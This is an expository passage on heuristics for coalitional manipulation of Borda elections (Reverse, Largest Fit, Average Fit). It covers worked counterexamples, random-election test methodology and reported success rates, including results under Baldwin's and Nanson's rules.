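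A limit on the number of objects also appears in a scheduling problem that Krause, Shen and Schwetman studied in 1975. A computer with n processors has to run many jobs, which all take one unit of time but need different amounts of memory. At most n jobs can run in the same time step, and together they cannot use more memory than the computer has. In the manipulators' version, each rival is a time step, its room is the available memory, and each score is a job. (In the scheduling problem of Xia and colleagues, by contrast, the rivals were the jobs.)

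Krause and colleagues analysed a simple scheduling heuristic. It takes the job that needs the most memory and runs it in the time step with the most free memory, provided a processor is free. If the job fits nowhere, the heuristic adds a time step. In the manipulation problem, rival candidates correspond to time steps. A coalition cannot add a rival, so it has to add a manipulator and try again.

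Largest Fit applies the same idea to a coalition of n manipulators:

1. Give p the highest score from every ballot.
2. Take the largest unused score and give it to the rival with the lowest current total among those with fewer than n scores.
3. Repeat step 2 until no scores are left.
4. If no rival is ahead of p, rearrange the table into ballots. Otherwise report failure.

After step 1, n(m−1) scores remain to be placed, which is 1,143 with 128 candidates and nine manipulators. (Davies and colleagues mistakenly print (n−1)m.)

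Largest Fit ignores how many scores a rival has yet to receive. Average Fit takes this into account by dividing each rival's remaining room by the number of scores still due to it. If the coalition had enough scores of exactly this average size, it could fill every rival's room perfectly. Since it doesn't, Average Fit serves the rival with the highest average first:

1. Give p the highest score from every ballot.
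2. Choose the rival with the most remaining room per score still due. If several are tied, choose the one that has received the fewest scores.
3. Give this rival the largest unused score that fits into its remaining room. If none fits, give it the largest unused score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no scores are left, then check the result as in Largest Fit.

Davies and colleagues chose some of these details by experiment. They found that in most cases it was vital to look for a score that fits instead of always using the largest one. Breaking ties in favour of the rival with the fewest scores worked better overall than breaking them arbitrarily, although in some elections only arbitrary tie-breaking found the smallest coalition.

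Both procedures need n as an input, because it determines each rival's room and the number of copies of each score. To find a coalition, we run each with n at the counting bound and increase n by one until the procedure succeeds.

### Both procedures on the four-candidate election

When rivals a, b and c start with 3, 4 and 5 points and p with none, Reverse needs three manipulators although two are enough. With two manipulators, p finishes on 6, so a, b and c can gain at most 3, 2 and 1 points. Largest Fit and Average Fit place the scores in the same way.

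| Score placed | Given to | Totals of a, b, c afterwards | Room per score due before this step (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 3, 4, 5 | – |
| 2 | a | 5, 4, 5 | 3/2, 2/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | b | 5, 6, 5 | 1/1, 2/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | a | 6, 6, 5 | 1/1, 0/1, 1/2 |
| 1 | c | 6, 6, 6 | full, 0/1, 1/2 |
| 0 | b | 6, 6, 6 | full, 0/1, 0/1 |
| 0 | c | 6, 6, 6 | full, full, 0/1 |

Largest Fit always chooses the candidate with the lowest total, while Average Fit compares averages. Before the second step, a and b both have an average of 1, and Average Fit chooses b because it has not received a score yet.

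Rival a has received 2 and 1, b has received 2 and 0, and c has received 1 and 0. If we list the scores in the order they arrived, the first row is 2, 2, 1, which is not a valid ballot. Swapping a's two scores and c's two scores gives the rows 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1, which are the ballots p, b, a, c and p, a, c, b.

The second step is decisive. Largest Fit and Average Fit place both 2s while the rivals' totals are still uneven, then use the smaller scores to even them out, whereas Reverse evens out the totals before it places the second 2.

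### Other elections on which Reverse fails

The same thing happens throughout the infinite family of elections on which Reverse fails. With six candidates, the rivals start with 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. Largest Fit gives them 4+2, 4+1, 3+1, 3+0 and 2+0, which brings all of them to 10. In general, rival i starts with m/2+i points and receives

(m − 2 − ⌊(i−1)/2⌋) + (m/2 − 1 − ⌈(i−1)/2⌉) = 3m/2 − 2 − i,

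so every rival finishes with 2m−2 points, the same as p.

Both procedures also solve the seven-candidate election of Zuckerman and colleagues with four manipulators, whereas Reverse needs five. A tie counts as failure in this election, so Average Fit has to reduce each rival's room by one point, but it needs no other change. Both procedures give the weakest rival all four 5s and bring the five strong rivals to exactly 28 points, one behind p.

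The advantage can be larger under other scoring rules. In the 13-candidate example of the previous section, a ballot gives 3 points for each of the first eleven places, 1 for the twelfth and 0 for the last. Four rivals lead p by 4 points and eight lead by 3. Eight manipulators are enough, but Reverse needs ten. With eight manipulators, p gains 24 points, so the four stronger rivals can each receive 20 points and the eight weaker ones 21 without overtaking p. Largest Fit first assigns all 80 of the 3s. Each weaker rival receives seven, reaching its limit. Each stronger rival receives six and has room for 2 more points, which two 1s fill exactly.

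Average Fit produces the same table. If we multiply the number of rivals of each kind by the same factor, Largest Fit still finds the smallest coalition, but Reverse needs more extra manipulators as the factor grows.

Under k-approval, where Reverse is exact, the two newer procedures are exact too. Every score is 1 or 0, and both procedures assign each 1 to a rival with room for it whenever there is one. If a 1 is left over, every rival either has received a 1 from all n manipulators or has no room left, so no other set of n ballots could have placed all the 1s.

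### Equal totals but different needs

The weakness of Largest Fit shows when the rivals' scores start far apart. Suppose 72 voters all cast the ballot a, b, c, p. Under Borda, a has 216 points, b has 144, c has 72 and p has none. A coalition needs at least 72 members to close a's 216-point lead over p, and 72 are enough if they all vote p, c, b, a, which brings every candidate to 216. No other set of 72 ballots works. Reverse finds these ballots easily because the rivals stay in the same order until they all tie at the end.

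Largest Fit has 72 copies each of the scores 2, 1 and 0 to place.

| Scores placed | Given to | Totals of a, b, c afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | 216, 144, 72 |
| 36 twos | c | 216, 144, 144 |
| 36 twos | b and c equally | 216, 180, 180 |
| 36 ones | b and c equally | 216, 198, 198 |
| 18 ones | b | 216, 216, 198 |
| 18 ones | a and b equally | 225, 225, 198 |
| 72 zeros | a and b | 225, 225, 198 |

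Largest Fit goes wrong after the first 36 scores, when b and c both have 144 points and room for 72 more. c has already received half of its 72 scores, so it needs an average of 2 from the remaining 36, while b needs an average of only 1 from all of its 72. Every remaining 2 must therefore go to c. But Largest Fit compares only their totals, which are equal, so it shares the 2s between them.

After the fourth row, c has all its 72 scores and its total is fixed at 198, though it could have taken another 18 points without overtaking p. Those 18 points go to a and b instead, and each finishes 9 points ahead of p.

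Each extra manipulator gives p 3 points but also raises the final totals of a and b by an average of 0.75 points each, so p gains only 2.25 points on them. p therefore needs four extra manipulators to make up 9 points. With 76 manipulators, Largest Fit leaves a, b and p on 228 points each.

For 2k identical ballots, with k divisible by 36, Davies and colleagues proved that Largest Fit needs at least k/9 − 3 more manipulators than the minimum of 2k. With 72 voters, this lower bound is one extra manipulator, while the actual number is four. The actual number is about k/9, or one for every 18 voters, so 7,200 identical ballots would require about 400 extra manipulators.

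So no fixed number of extra manipulators is enough for Largest Fit, even with only four candidates, and it cannot have a guarantee like Reverse's. The error in this family stays at about 5.6 percent of the coalition's size, so a guarantee that limits the error to some percentage is still possible.

This example led Davies and colleagues to design Average Fit. At the start, a has no room, b has room for 72 points and c has room for 144, so their average room per score due is 0, 1 and 2. Whenever c receives a 2, its room and the number of scores it is still due shrink in proportion, so its average stays at 2. Average Fit therefore gives all the 2s to c, all the 1s to b and all the 0s to a, which is the only solution.

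### Elections on which Average Fit fails

Average Fit is not always better than Largest Fit. Davies and colleagues could not construct a simple counterexample by hand, but a search through random elections found one with eight candidates. The rivals start with 41, 34, 30, 27, 27, 26 and 25 points, and p starts with 14.

Three manipulators would raise p only to 35, still behind the strongest rival. Four raise it to 42, which leaves the rivals room for 1, 8, 12, 15, 15, 16 and 17 points, or 84 in total. Four ballots must give the rivals exactly 4·(0+1+…+6) = 84 points, so a successful table has to fill every rival's room exactly. The last column shows the scores Average Fit has placed with only nine left to place.

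| Starting score | Room | Largest Fit | Average Fit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 34 | 8 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| 30 | 12 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 3 |
| 27 | 15 | 6, 4, 3, 2 | 6, 4, 4 |
| 27 | 15 | 6, 5, 3, 1 | 6, 5, 3 |
| 26 | 16 | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 25 | 17 | 6, 5, 4, 2 | 6, 5, 4, 2 |

Largest Fit gives each rival exactly as many points as it has room for. Average Fit is left with one 2, four 1s and four 0s. The strongest rival still needs four scores and the next five need one each, but each of the six has room for only one more point, so the 2 doesn't fit anywhere. Average Fit gives it to the strongest rival, which finishes with 43 points against 42 for p, so Average Fit needs a fifth manipulator. Reverse also needs five, so Largest Fit is the only one of the three to find the smallest coalition.

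The 2010 paper by Davies and colleagues contains a second example, with rivals on 67, 60, 59, 58, 58, 52 and 52 points and p on 42. Four manipulators again leave the rivals room for exactly 84 points. Davies and colleagues found no pattern in the two elections that would extend to an infinite family. But neither election has any slack, so a single misplaced point causes failure. If a tie counted as failure, four manipulators would be too few in both elections, whatever procedure they used.

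All three procedures can fail on the same election, such as the one from Keller and colleagues in which the rivals start with 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 points and p with none. Two manipulators can bring everyone to 10, for example by giving the rivals 4+1, 4+0, 3+1, 2+2 and 3+0, but none of the procedures finds a table that does this.

Reverse and Largest Fit both leave one rival on 11 points. Average Fit does worse, leaving one on 12, as *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* reports. Average Fit avoids a bad fit for as long as possible, which can make the last one worse. Here it first gives the rivals 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. One of the rivals that started with 6 is then on 10 and has no room, while each of the others has room for one point. The unused scores are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Average Fit places the 1s and 0s first because they fit, so the 2 goes to the rival that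 was already full.

### How the three procedures compare

The following table gives the number of manipulators that each procedure needs. A tie counts as success, except in the second row.

| Election | Smallest coalition | Reverse | Largest Fit | Average Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals on 3, 4, 5; p on 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Seven candidates, from Zuckerman and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 candidates, scores of 3, 1 and 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
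| 72 identical ballots, four candidates | 72 | 72 | 76 | 72 |
| Rivals on 41, 34, 30, 27, 27, 26, 25; p on 14 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Rivals on 5, 6, 6, 6, 7; p on 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Largest Fit does better than Reverse in some elections and worse in others, and the same is true of Largest Fit and Average Fit. The comparison between Reverse and Average Fit is still open. By 2014, Davies and colleagues had not found any Borda election in which Reverse needs fewer manipulators than Average Fit. In the last row of the table, both need three, although Reverse comes one point closer to succeeding with two.

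In 2010 they hoped to prove that Average Fit is never worse than Reverse, and to find a guarantee for it. Reverse needs at most one extra manipulator under Borda, so the first result would give Average Fit the same guarantee. In 2019, Keller and colleagues still described the lack of a provable guarantee as a disadvantage of both procedures, and no bound for Average Fit appears to have been published since.

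A coalition that wants such a guarantee can run both Reverse and Average Fit and use the smaller set of ballots. Under Borda, it then needs at most one extra manipulator. This takes little extra computation, because the coalition has to run Average Fit only once, with one manipulator fewer than Reverse needs.

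## How are heuristics tested on random elections?

The elections in the previous section show that Reverse, Largest Fit and Average Fit can all fail, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers generate thousands of random elections, run each heuristic on all of them and compare the sizes of its coalitions with the smallest possible. The results depend on which distribution the ballots are drawn from, which candidate is chosen as p, how the researchers find n*, and what they count as an error.

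### Impartial culture

The simplest source of ballots is impartial culture, in which every voter picks one of the m! rankings independently and with equal probability. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 163 papers from three major AI conferences and found that about 55 percent of those with ranked ballots used impartial culture. Impartial culture has no parameters, so every paper that uses it draws from the same distribution. But it is unrealistic, because no candidate is more popular than another except by chance.

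These chance differences determine how large a coalition has to be. Under Borda, a random ballot gives each candidate (m−1)/2 points on average, with a variance of (m²−1)/12. A candidate's score from N voters therefore has a standard deviation of √(N(m²−1)/12). With 128 candidates and 128 voters, that is about 418 points around an average of 8,128. Each manipulator gives 127 points to p, so a small coalition can overturn typical differences. Since the standard deviation grows with √N, quadrupling the number of voters only doubles the number of manipulators needed.

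### The urn model

In the urn model, ballots resemble one another. The urn starts with one copy of each of the m! rankings. Each voter draws a ranking at random and returns it with b extra copies. If b is zero, this is impartial culture.

Davies and colleagues set b to m!, as did Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, whose set-up they adapted. After the first draw, the urn contains 2·m! ballots. Of these, m!+1 match the first ballot, namely the original and its m! copies. The second ballot therefore matches the first with probability

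(m!+1) / (2·m!) = 1/2 + 1/(2·m!).

This is 52 percent with four candidates and 50.001 percent with eight.

Later voters are even more likely to repeat a ballot. Before the k-th draw, the urn contains k·m! ballots, of which m! are originals, so the k-th voter draws an original with probability 1/k and otherwise draws a copy of an earlier voter's ballot. With many candidates, 128 voters cast about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/128 = 5.4 different rankings on average. The probability that all N voters cast the same ballot is about 1/2 · 2/3 · … · (N−1)/N = 1/N, or one in four with four voters.

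Smaller values of b give more varied electorates. If b is a tenth of m!, the second ballot has a 9 percent chance of matching the first, and 128 voters cast about 27 different rankings. According to Boehmer and colleagues, common choices for the contagion, b/m!, include 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The tests of Borda heuristics use the highest of these values. This puts Largest Fit at a disadvantage, since it can need many extra manipulators when all the voters cast the same ballot.

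### Other sources of ballots

The Mallows model starts from a central ranking, which may represent the candidates' true quality. The probability of a ballot is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of candidate pairs that the ballot orders differently from the central ranking. φ ranges from 0, where every ballot matches the central ranking, to 1, which gives impartial culture. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the probability that a voter casts the central ranking is 38 percent, and the probability of its reverse is 5 percent.

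If φ stays fixed, voters become more alike as candidates are added. At φ = 0.5, a ballot disagrees with the central ranking on average on 27 percent of all pairs of candidates when there are four candidates, but on only 1.5 percent when there are 128. A normalised version of the model adjusts φ to keep the expected share of disagreements constant. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) describes this version as well suited to experiments with varying numbers of candidates.

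Euclidean models place voters and candidates at random points, for example in a square, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Candidates near the centre tend to receive more Borda points than those near the edge. Their lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, whereas leads under impartial culture grow only with the square root of that number. In a large electorate, a candidate p near the edge therefore needs a much larger coalition than under impartial culture.

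Researchers can also use real ballots, many of which are available in PrefLib, an online library of preference data that includes Glasgow city council elections and a survey about sushi. However, many real elections have only three or four candidates. Walsh used resampling to create larger elections from real data. In one test, he started with rankings of 32 NASA spacecraft trajectories by ten teams of scientists. To get more than ten voters, he drew repeatedly from the ten ballots. To get more than 32 candidates, he duplicated the trajectories and broke the resulting ties at random, so a test election with 128 candidates, for example, is only partly real.

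### Mapping a test set

Taking test elections from several sources doesn't guarantee variety, because different models can produce similar elections. In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) check for this by measuring how different each pair of elections is and then placing the elections on a plane so that similar ones are close together. Four artificial elections, called the compass, serve as reference points. In the first, all voters have the same ranking. In the second, every ranking is equally common. In the third, two groups of voters have opposite rankings. In the fourth, the voters agree only on which half of the candidates is better.

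An exact comparison of two elections would find the matching of candidates and voters that makes their ballots as similar as possible. *How Similar Are Two Elections?* (2026) presents distances based on such matchings as basic tools for comparing elections, but computing them is NP-hard. Computing a map of elections with only 10 candidates and 50 voters took several weeks on a computing cluster.

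Szufa and colleagues therefore use only the share of voters who rank each candidate in each position. To compare two elections, they match the candidates so that these shares differ as little as possible, with larger penalties for positions that are further apart. The method cannot distinguish the ballots a, b, c, d; a, c, b, d; and d, b, c, a from two ballots a, b, c, d and one ballot d, c, b, a. But under Borda, a, b, c and d score 6, 5, 4 and 3 in both elections. Positions determine the scores under any scoring rule, so the lost detail does not affect manipulation under these rules.

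Researchers can colour such a map by an algorithm's performance. For these heuristics, the colour could show the number of extra manipulators, to reveal whether failures are concentrated in one kind of electorate. The original method compares only elections with equal numbers of candidates. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) extends it to elections of different sizes and maps a large part of PrefLib.

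### What counts as success

The most common measure for Borda heuristics is the share of elections in which a heuristic finds a coalition of size n*. Two others are the mean and maximum number of extra manipulators across elections. The five Borda elections compared at the end of the previous section show how these measures can conflict.

| Heuristic | Smallest coalition found | Mean extra manipulators | Largest excess |
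|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Largest Fit | 3 of 5 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Average Fit | 3 of 5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Largest Fit finds the smallest coalition as often as Average Fit, but it has the worst mean because of one large error. For Reverse, the mean adds no information beyond the failure rate, since each failure under Borda uses exactly one extra manipulator. The largest excess depends on the sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare, serious failure.

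All three measures require n*, because a heuristic's output alone doesn't show whether a smaller coalition could have succeeded. A lower bound such as the counting bound establishes n* only when it equals the heuristic's output.

Researchers can still compare heuristics without n*. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, did this for two rules that eliminate candidates by their Borda scores. They could not compute n* for elections with up to 128 candidates, so they reported only the average coalition size for each heuristic. The difference between two averages equals the difference in mean extra manipulators, but it doesn't show how far either heuristic is from the optimum.

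A fourth measure fixes the size of the coalition and counts how often the heuristic wrongly reports failure. This requires proof that a coalition of that size can or cannot succeed. The error rate depends heavily on the sizes tested. If n* is 9 and the test covers every coalition size from 1 to 20, Reverse can be wrong only at size 9, so its error rate is at most 5 percent even if it never finds the smallest coalition.

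### The main experiments on Borda elections

Davies and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the number of other voters, using 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 for each. For each of the 36 combinations, they generated 1,000 elections from impartial culture and 1,000 from the urn model. Removing duplicates left about 64,200 elections.

To find n*, they used the Gecode solver only when quicker checks could not determine whether Reverse had used one manipulator too many. The solver had to assign each rival a score on each ballot without repeating a score on any ballot or letting a rival's total exceed its room. For rivals with equal room, an extra condition on the first ballot kept the solver from searching through solutions that differed only by swapping those rivals.

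Davies and colleagues don't say how they chose p, but their figures suggest that it was the candidate with the lowest score. In the urn elections with 128 candidates, the smallest coalition averaged 37.7 members, compared with about 42 other voters. A randomly chosen candidate would need only about half as many manipulators as there are other voters, even if all those voters cast the same ballot. p also has the lowest score in both of the eight-candidate elections that they published as failures of Average Fit. Walsh, by contrast, asked whether manipulators could elect a candidate chosen at random. Testing with the weakest candidate involves larger coalitions and provides little evidence of how the heuristics perform for a close runner-up.

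Removing duplicates also changes what the percentages mean. With four candidates, fewer than half of the 6,000 elections from impartial culture remained. In the urn model with eight or more candidates, between 429 and 506 of every 6,000 elections are missing from the results. The 1/N rule predicts about 490 elections in which all voters cast the same ballot, so these unanimous elections probably account for most of the duplicates. The published percentages therefore describe a set of distinct elections, in which unanimous elections make up a much smaller share than they would in a random sample.

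### Sources of error

Davies and colleagues excluded the elections that the solver left undecided, all but one of which came from impartial culture. This can change a heuristic's overall success rate by only about half a percentage point, but it can change a small failure rate considerably. Average Fit missed the optimum in 432 of the solved impartial-culture elections, and if it also failed in all 177 undecided ones, its failures would rise by about 40 percent. Neither of the newer heuristics found a smaller coalition than Reverse in the undecided elections, so all three failed in any of them where a smaller coalition can succeed.

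A test must also either include or discard elections that p has already won. In these elections the smallest coalition has no members, and any sensible heuristic finds it. In a separate test with five candidates and five other voters, Narodytska and colleagues generated 3,000 elections and discarded about 20 percent, in which p was already winning. They found n* for the rest by brute force. If a heuristic succeeded in 75 percent of the remaining elections, including the discarded ones would raise its success rate to about 80 percent. Success rates are therefore not directly comparable between tests that treat these elections differently.

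Sampling error is small in the main experiments. For a true success rate of 75 percent, a sample of 1,000 elections gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Pooling the roughly 6,000 elections with a given number of candidates reduces it to 1.1 points. Comparisons between heuristics are usually even more precise, because they were all run on the same elections.

A random sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 0.3 percent of elections, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of containing none. Reverse never beat Average Fit in the 64,031 solved elections, which suggests that it does so in fewer than about one in 21,000 elections of this kind but gives no limit for other kinds.

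The tests cover only two kinds of electorate, and a larger sample would not change that. In one, voters have no common preferences. In the other, they often form a few large blocs, with identical ballots within each bloc. Hard cases may require a combination of conditions that neither model produces often. In an earlier study of weighted veto elections, Walsh found hard manipulation problems when the ballots were highly correlated and the election was evenly balanced. Adding a single voter with an independent ballot made these problems easy.

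The tested elections are also unusual in size. Boehmer and colleagues say that typical political elections have at most 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters, and that elections within institutions have at most 30 candidates. In the Borda tests, half of the size combinations have 32 candidates or more, and none has more than 128 other voters. An average over all sizes therefore gives much weight to elections with many more candidates than usual. The results for 4, 8 and 16 candidates are more relevant to ordinary elections.

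### Common practice and recommendations

These limitations are common in the field. In the survey by Boehmer and colleagues, about half of the papers with ranked ballots used only one source of data, about 62 percent used only synthetic ballots, and 16 percent relied on impartial culture alone. More recent papers tend to use more sources. For example, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) tests its methods on six synthetic models as well as real datasets.

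For ranked ballots, Boehmer and colleagues recommend real data, Euclidean models with several dimensions, the normalised Mallows model, and urn models with low contagion. They would keep impartial culture mainly for comparison with earlier papers. They also suggest highly structured elections, such as single-peaked ones, because they can reveal effects that are hard to spot elsewhere.

The main Borda tests use only one of the recommended sources, the yardstick, because their urn model's contagion is too high to qualify. Davies and colleagues proposed trying other values of b and real ballots in 2010, but their 2014 paper still reports results for the original two sets of elections.

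## How often do the heuristics find the smallest coalition?

In random Borda elections, Average Fit finds the smallest coalition about 99 percent of the time, although nobody has proved a limit on how many extra manipulators it may need. Reverse never needs more than one extra manipulator, but it finds the smallest coalition only about 75 percent of the time. These percentages come from the main experiments of Davies and colleagues, who determined the smallest coalition size, n*, in 64,031 elections and counted a tie for first place as a success.

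### Success rates

The table shows the percentage of elections in which each heuristic needed only n* manipulators. It covers 32,502 elections from impartial culture, where all rankings are equally likely, and 31,529 from the urn model, where many voters cast identical ballots.

| Candidates | Reverse, impartial culture | Largest Fit, impartial culture | Average Fit, impartial culture | Reverse, urn | Largest Fit, urn | Average Fit, urn |
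|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 66.3 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 99.3 | 85.6 | 50.1 | 99.9 |
| 16 | 76.8 | 81.9 | 98.6 | 79.2 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| 32 | 71.1 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 72.4 | 36.3 | 99.5 |
| 64 | 66.8 | 80.0 | 98.4 | 67.6 | 33.0 | 99.7 |
| 128 | 65.6 | 79.9 | 98.0 | 64.5 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| All | 74.9 | 83.0 | 98.7 | 76.3 | 41.7 | 99.7 |

The 2014 paper reports that Reverse found the smallest coalition in 65.3 percent of elections with 128 candidates under impartial culture. The counts in the 2011 paper by Davies and colleagues, 3,897 successes in 5,942 elections, give 65.6 percent.

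Reverse is about equally reliable under impartial culture and in the urn elections, and it becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Under impartial culture, Largest Fit is slightly less reliable than Reverse with four candidates and more reliable with eight or more. In the urn elections, it is much less reliable than Reverse at every size. Average Fit found the smallest coalition in all 6,700 elections with four candidates.

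The largest errors look different when set against what is known about each heuristic in the worst case.

| Heuristic | Limit on extra manipulators under Borda | Most used, impartial culture | Most used, urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest Fit | no fixed limit | 2 | 14 |
| Average Fit | none known | 1 | 1 |

### Reverse often needs its extra ballot

Reverse used one extra manipulator, the most the theorem allows, in about a quarter of the elections in each set. This happened in 8,152 of the impartial culture elections and 7,488 of the urn elections.

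The average coalition sizes confirm this. The next table gives the average of n* and the average number of extra manipulators, calculated from the averages that Davies and colleagues report. Those averages are rounded, so the differences may be off by 0.01.

| Candidates | n*, impartial culture | Extra: Reverse | Extra: Largest Fit | Extra: Average Fit | n*, urn | Extra: Reverse | Extra: Largest Fit | Extra: Average Fit |
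|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.30 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 42.21 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 6.33 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 32.67 | 0.15 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 7.08 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 34.08 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 7.86 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 35.06 | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 8.62 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 36.76 | 0.33 | 2.16 | 0.01 |
| 128 | 9.29 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 37.70 | 0.36 | 2.28 | 0.01 |

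When Reverse misses the smallest coalition, it uses exactly one manipulator too many, so its average excess over the optimum should equal its failure rate. With 128 candidates under impartial culture, Reverse uses 9.63 manipulators on average and the optimum is 9.29. The difference of 0.34 matches the failure rate of 34.4 percent. The two figures also match in the other rows.

The smallest coalitions are larger with four candidates than with eight, probably because of removing duplicate elections, which are most common when there are few candidates and few voters. The remaining four-candidate elections tend to have many voters and so require larger coalitions.

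The proof of Reverse's guarantee helps explain why it fails more often with more candidates. Reverse can miss a winning set of ballots only if p finishes at or above the average score of the strong rivals but below the highest. With four candidates, the highest rival is at most one point above this average. Scores are whole numbers, so Reverse can fail only if p finishes exactly level with the average, in which case a winning set of ballots would have to leave every strong rival level with p. With 128 candidates, the highest rival can be up to 63 points above the average, and p can finish anywhere in between.

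Whether one extra manipulator matters depends on the size of the coalition. Reverse's average excess is less than 0.2 percent of the average smallest coalition in the urn elections with four candidates, and almost 4 percent under impartial culture with 128 candidates.

### Why similar ballots hurt Largest Fit

Under impartial culture, Largest Fit's average excess is close to its failure rate, so when it fails, it nearly always needs only one extra manipulator. In the urn elections with 128 candidates, it fails 69 percent of the time and needs about 3.3 extra manipulators on average when it does.

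Davies and colleagues attribute this to the many identical ballots in urn elections, which produce score patterns like those they constructed to defeat Largest Fit. If most voters cast the same ballot, the rivals' scores are far apart. Largest Fit then favours the weakest rival only until that rival catches up with the next one, but the weakest rival needs a high score from almost every manipulator to use all its room.

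Largest Fit can miss the smallest coalition even with very few voters. If four voters all cast the ballot a, b, c, p, four manipulators can make p a co-winner by casting the reverse ballot, but Largest Fit needs five.

Coalition size also contributes to the difference between the two models. With 128 candidates, Largest Fit exceeds the average smallest coalition by 2.2 percent under impartial culture and 6.0 percent in the urn elections. Because the smallest coalitions are also about four times as large in the urn elections, the average excess rises from 0.20 to 2.28 manipulators.

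### Average Fit's rare failures

Average Fit missed the smallest coalition in 432 impartial culture elections and 83 urn elections. It never needed more manipulators than Reverse in any of the 64,031 elections, so in this sample it stayed within Reverse's guarantee of at most one manipulator more than the minimum.

Average Fit also found the smallest coalition in most of the elections where Reverse needed an extra manipulator. It did so in 7,720 of 8,152 such elections (95 percent) from impartial culture and 7,405 of 7,488 (99 percent) from the urn model.

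Largest Fit found a smaller coalition than Average Fit in only 12 elections, 11 of them from impartial culture, so running both heuristics would reduce the total number of failures from 515 to 503.

Average Fit's failure rate was about five times as high under impartial culture as in the urn elections. A likely reason is that coalitions are smaller under impartial culture. *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* describes small coalitions as harder for Average Fit. With more manipulators, there are more copies of each score to distribute, so a poor early choice is easier to make up for. But coalition size cannot be the whole explanation, because Average Fit's failures there increase from 41 with 8 candidates to 121 with 128 candidates, even though the average coalition also grows.

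### Using two heuristics to prove that a coalition is the smallest

Reverse's guarantee can sometimes be used to show that a coalition found by another heuristic is the smallest possible. If Reverse needs r manipulators and the other heuristic succeeds with r−1, then n* = r−1.

In the eight-candidate election with p on 14 points, for example, Reverse and Average Fit need five manipulators, but Largest Fit needs four, which proves that n* is four.

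In the published counts, Average Fit improved on Reverse in 15,125 elections, and Largest Fit did so in another 12. Together they certify the smallest coalition in 15,137 elections, or 24 percent of those solved.

In the other 48,894 elections, neither heuristic improved on Reverse. Reverse's answer was optimal in 48,391 of them (99 percent), and all three heuristics missed a smaller coalition in the remaining 503. So when neither heuristic improves on Reverse, that is strong evidence that Reverse's answer is optimal, at least in elections like these.

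The counting bound can give a proof in some of these cases. Davies and colleagues don't report how often their simplified checks of the bound were enough, so we don't know what share of these cases a coalition could certify without a solver.

### Baldwin's and Nanson's rules

The same heuristics do worse under Baldwin's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round, and Nanson's rule, which eliminates every candidate below the average score. Narodytska and colleagues proved that finding a winning ballot under either rule is NP-hard even for a single manipulator, whereas Reverse solves that case exactly under Borda.

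The experiments compared the three heuristics and two new ones on elections with five candidates and five other voters. The new heuristics, Eliminate and RevEliminate, rank p first and order the rivals by when they would currently be eliminated. Eliminate puts the rival who would be eliminated first in last place, and RevEliminate puts that rival in second place. The table shows the percentage of elections in which each heuristic found the smallest coalition.

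| Rule and model | Reverse | Largest Fit | Average Fit | Eliminate | RevEliminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, impartial culture | 74.4 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 62.2 | 75.2 |
| Nanson, impartial culture | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| Baldwin, urn | 75.1 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 68.9 | 83.4 |
| Nanson, urn | 78.1 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 79.4 |

Under Borda, in elections of the same size, Reverse succeeded in about 96 percent of cases and Average Fit in more than 99 percent. Largest Fit succeeded in 98.8 percent under impartial culture and 92.7 percent under the urn model. The elimination rounds therefore account for most of the failures in the table, and even the heuristics designed for those rounds do not solve the problem.

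For larger elections, where n* is unknown, only average coalition sizes are available. The following averages are for 128 candidates and 128 other voters.

| Rule and model | Reverse | Largest Fit | Average Fit | Eliminate | RevEliminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, impartial culture | 12.13 | 12.24 | 12.41 | 13.37 | 16.06 |
| Nanson, impartial culture | 12.07 | 12.09 | 13.00 | 12.60 | 17.90 |
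| Baldwin, urn | 82.19 | 81.82 | 83.62 | 95.37 | 91.80 |
| Nanson, urn | 87.18 | 87.55 | 86.76 | 97.02 | 99.43 |

Average Fit loses its advantage here and needs more manipulators than Reverse in three of the four rows. RevEliminate, the best heuristic for Baldwin's rule in the small urn elections, needs about 10 more manipulators than Reverse in the large ones.

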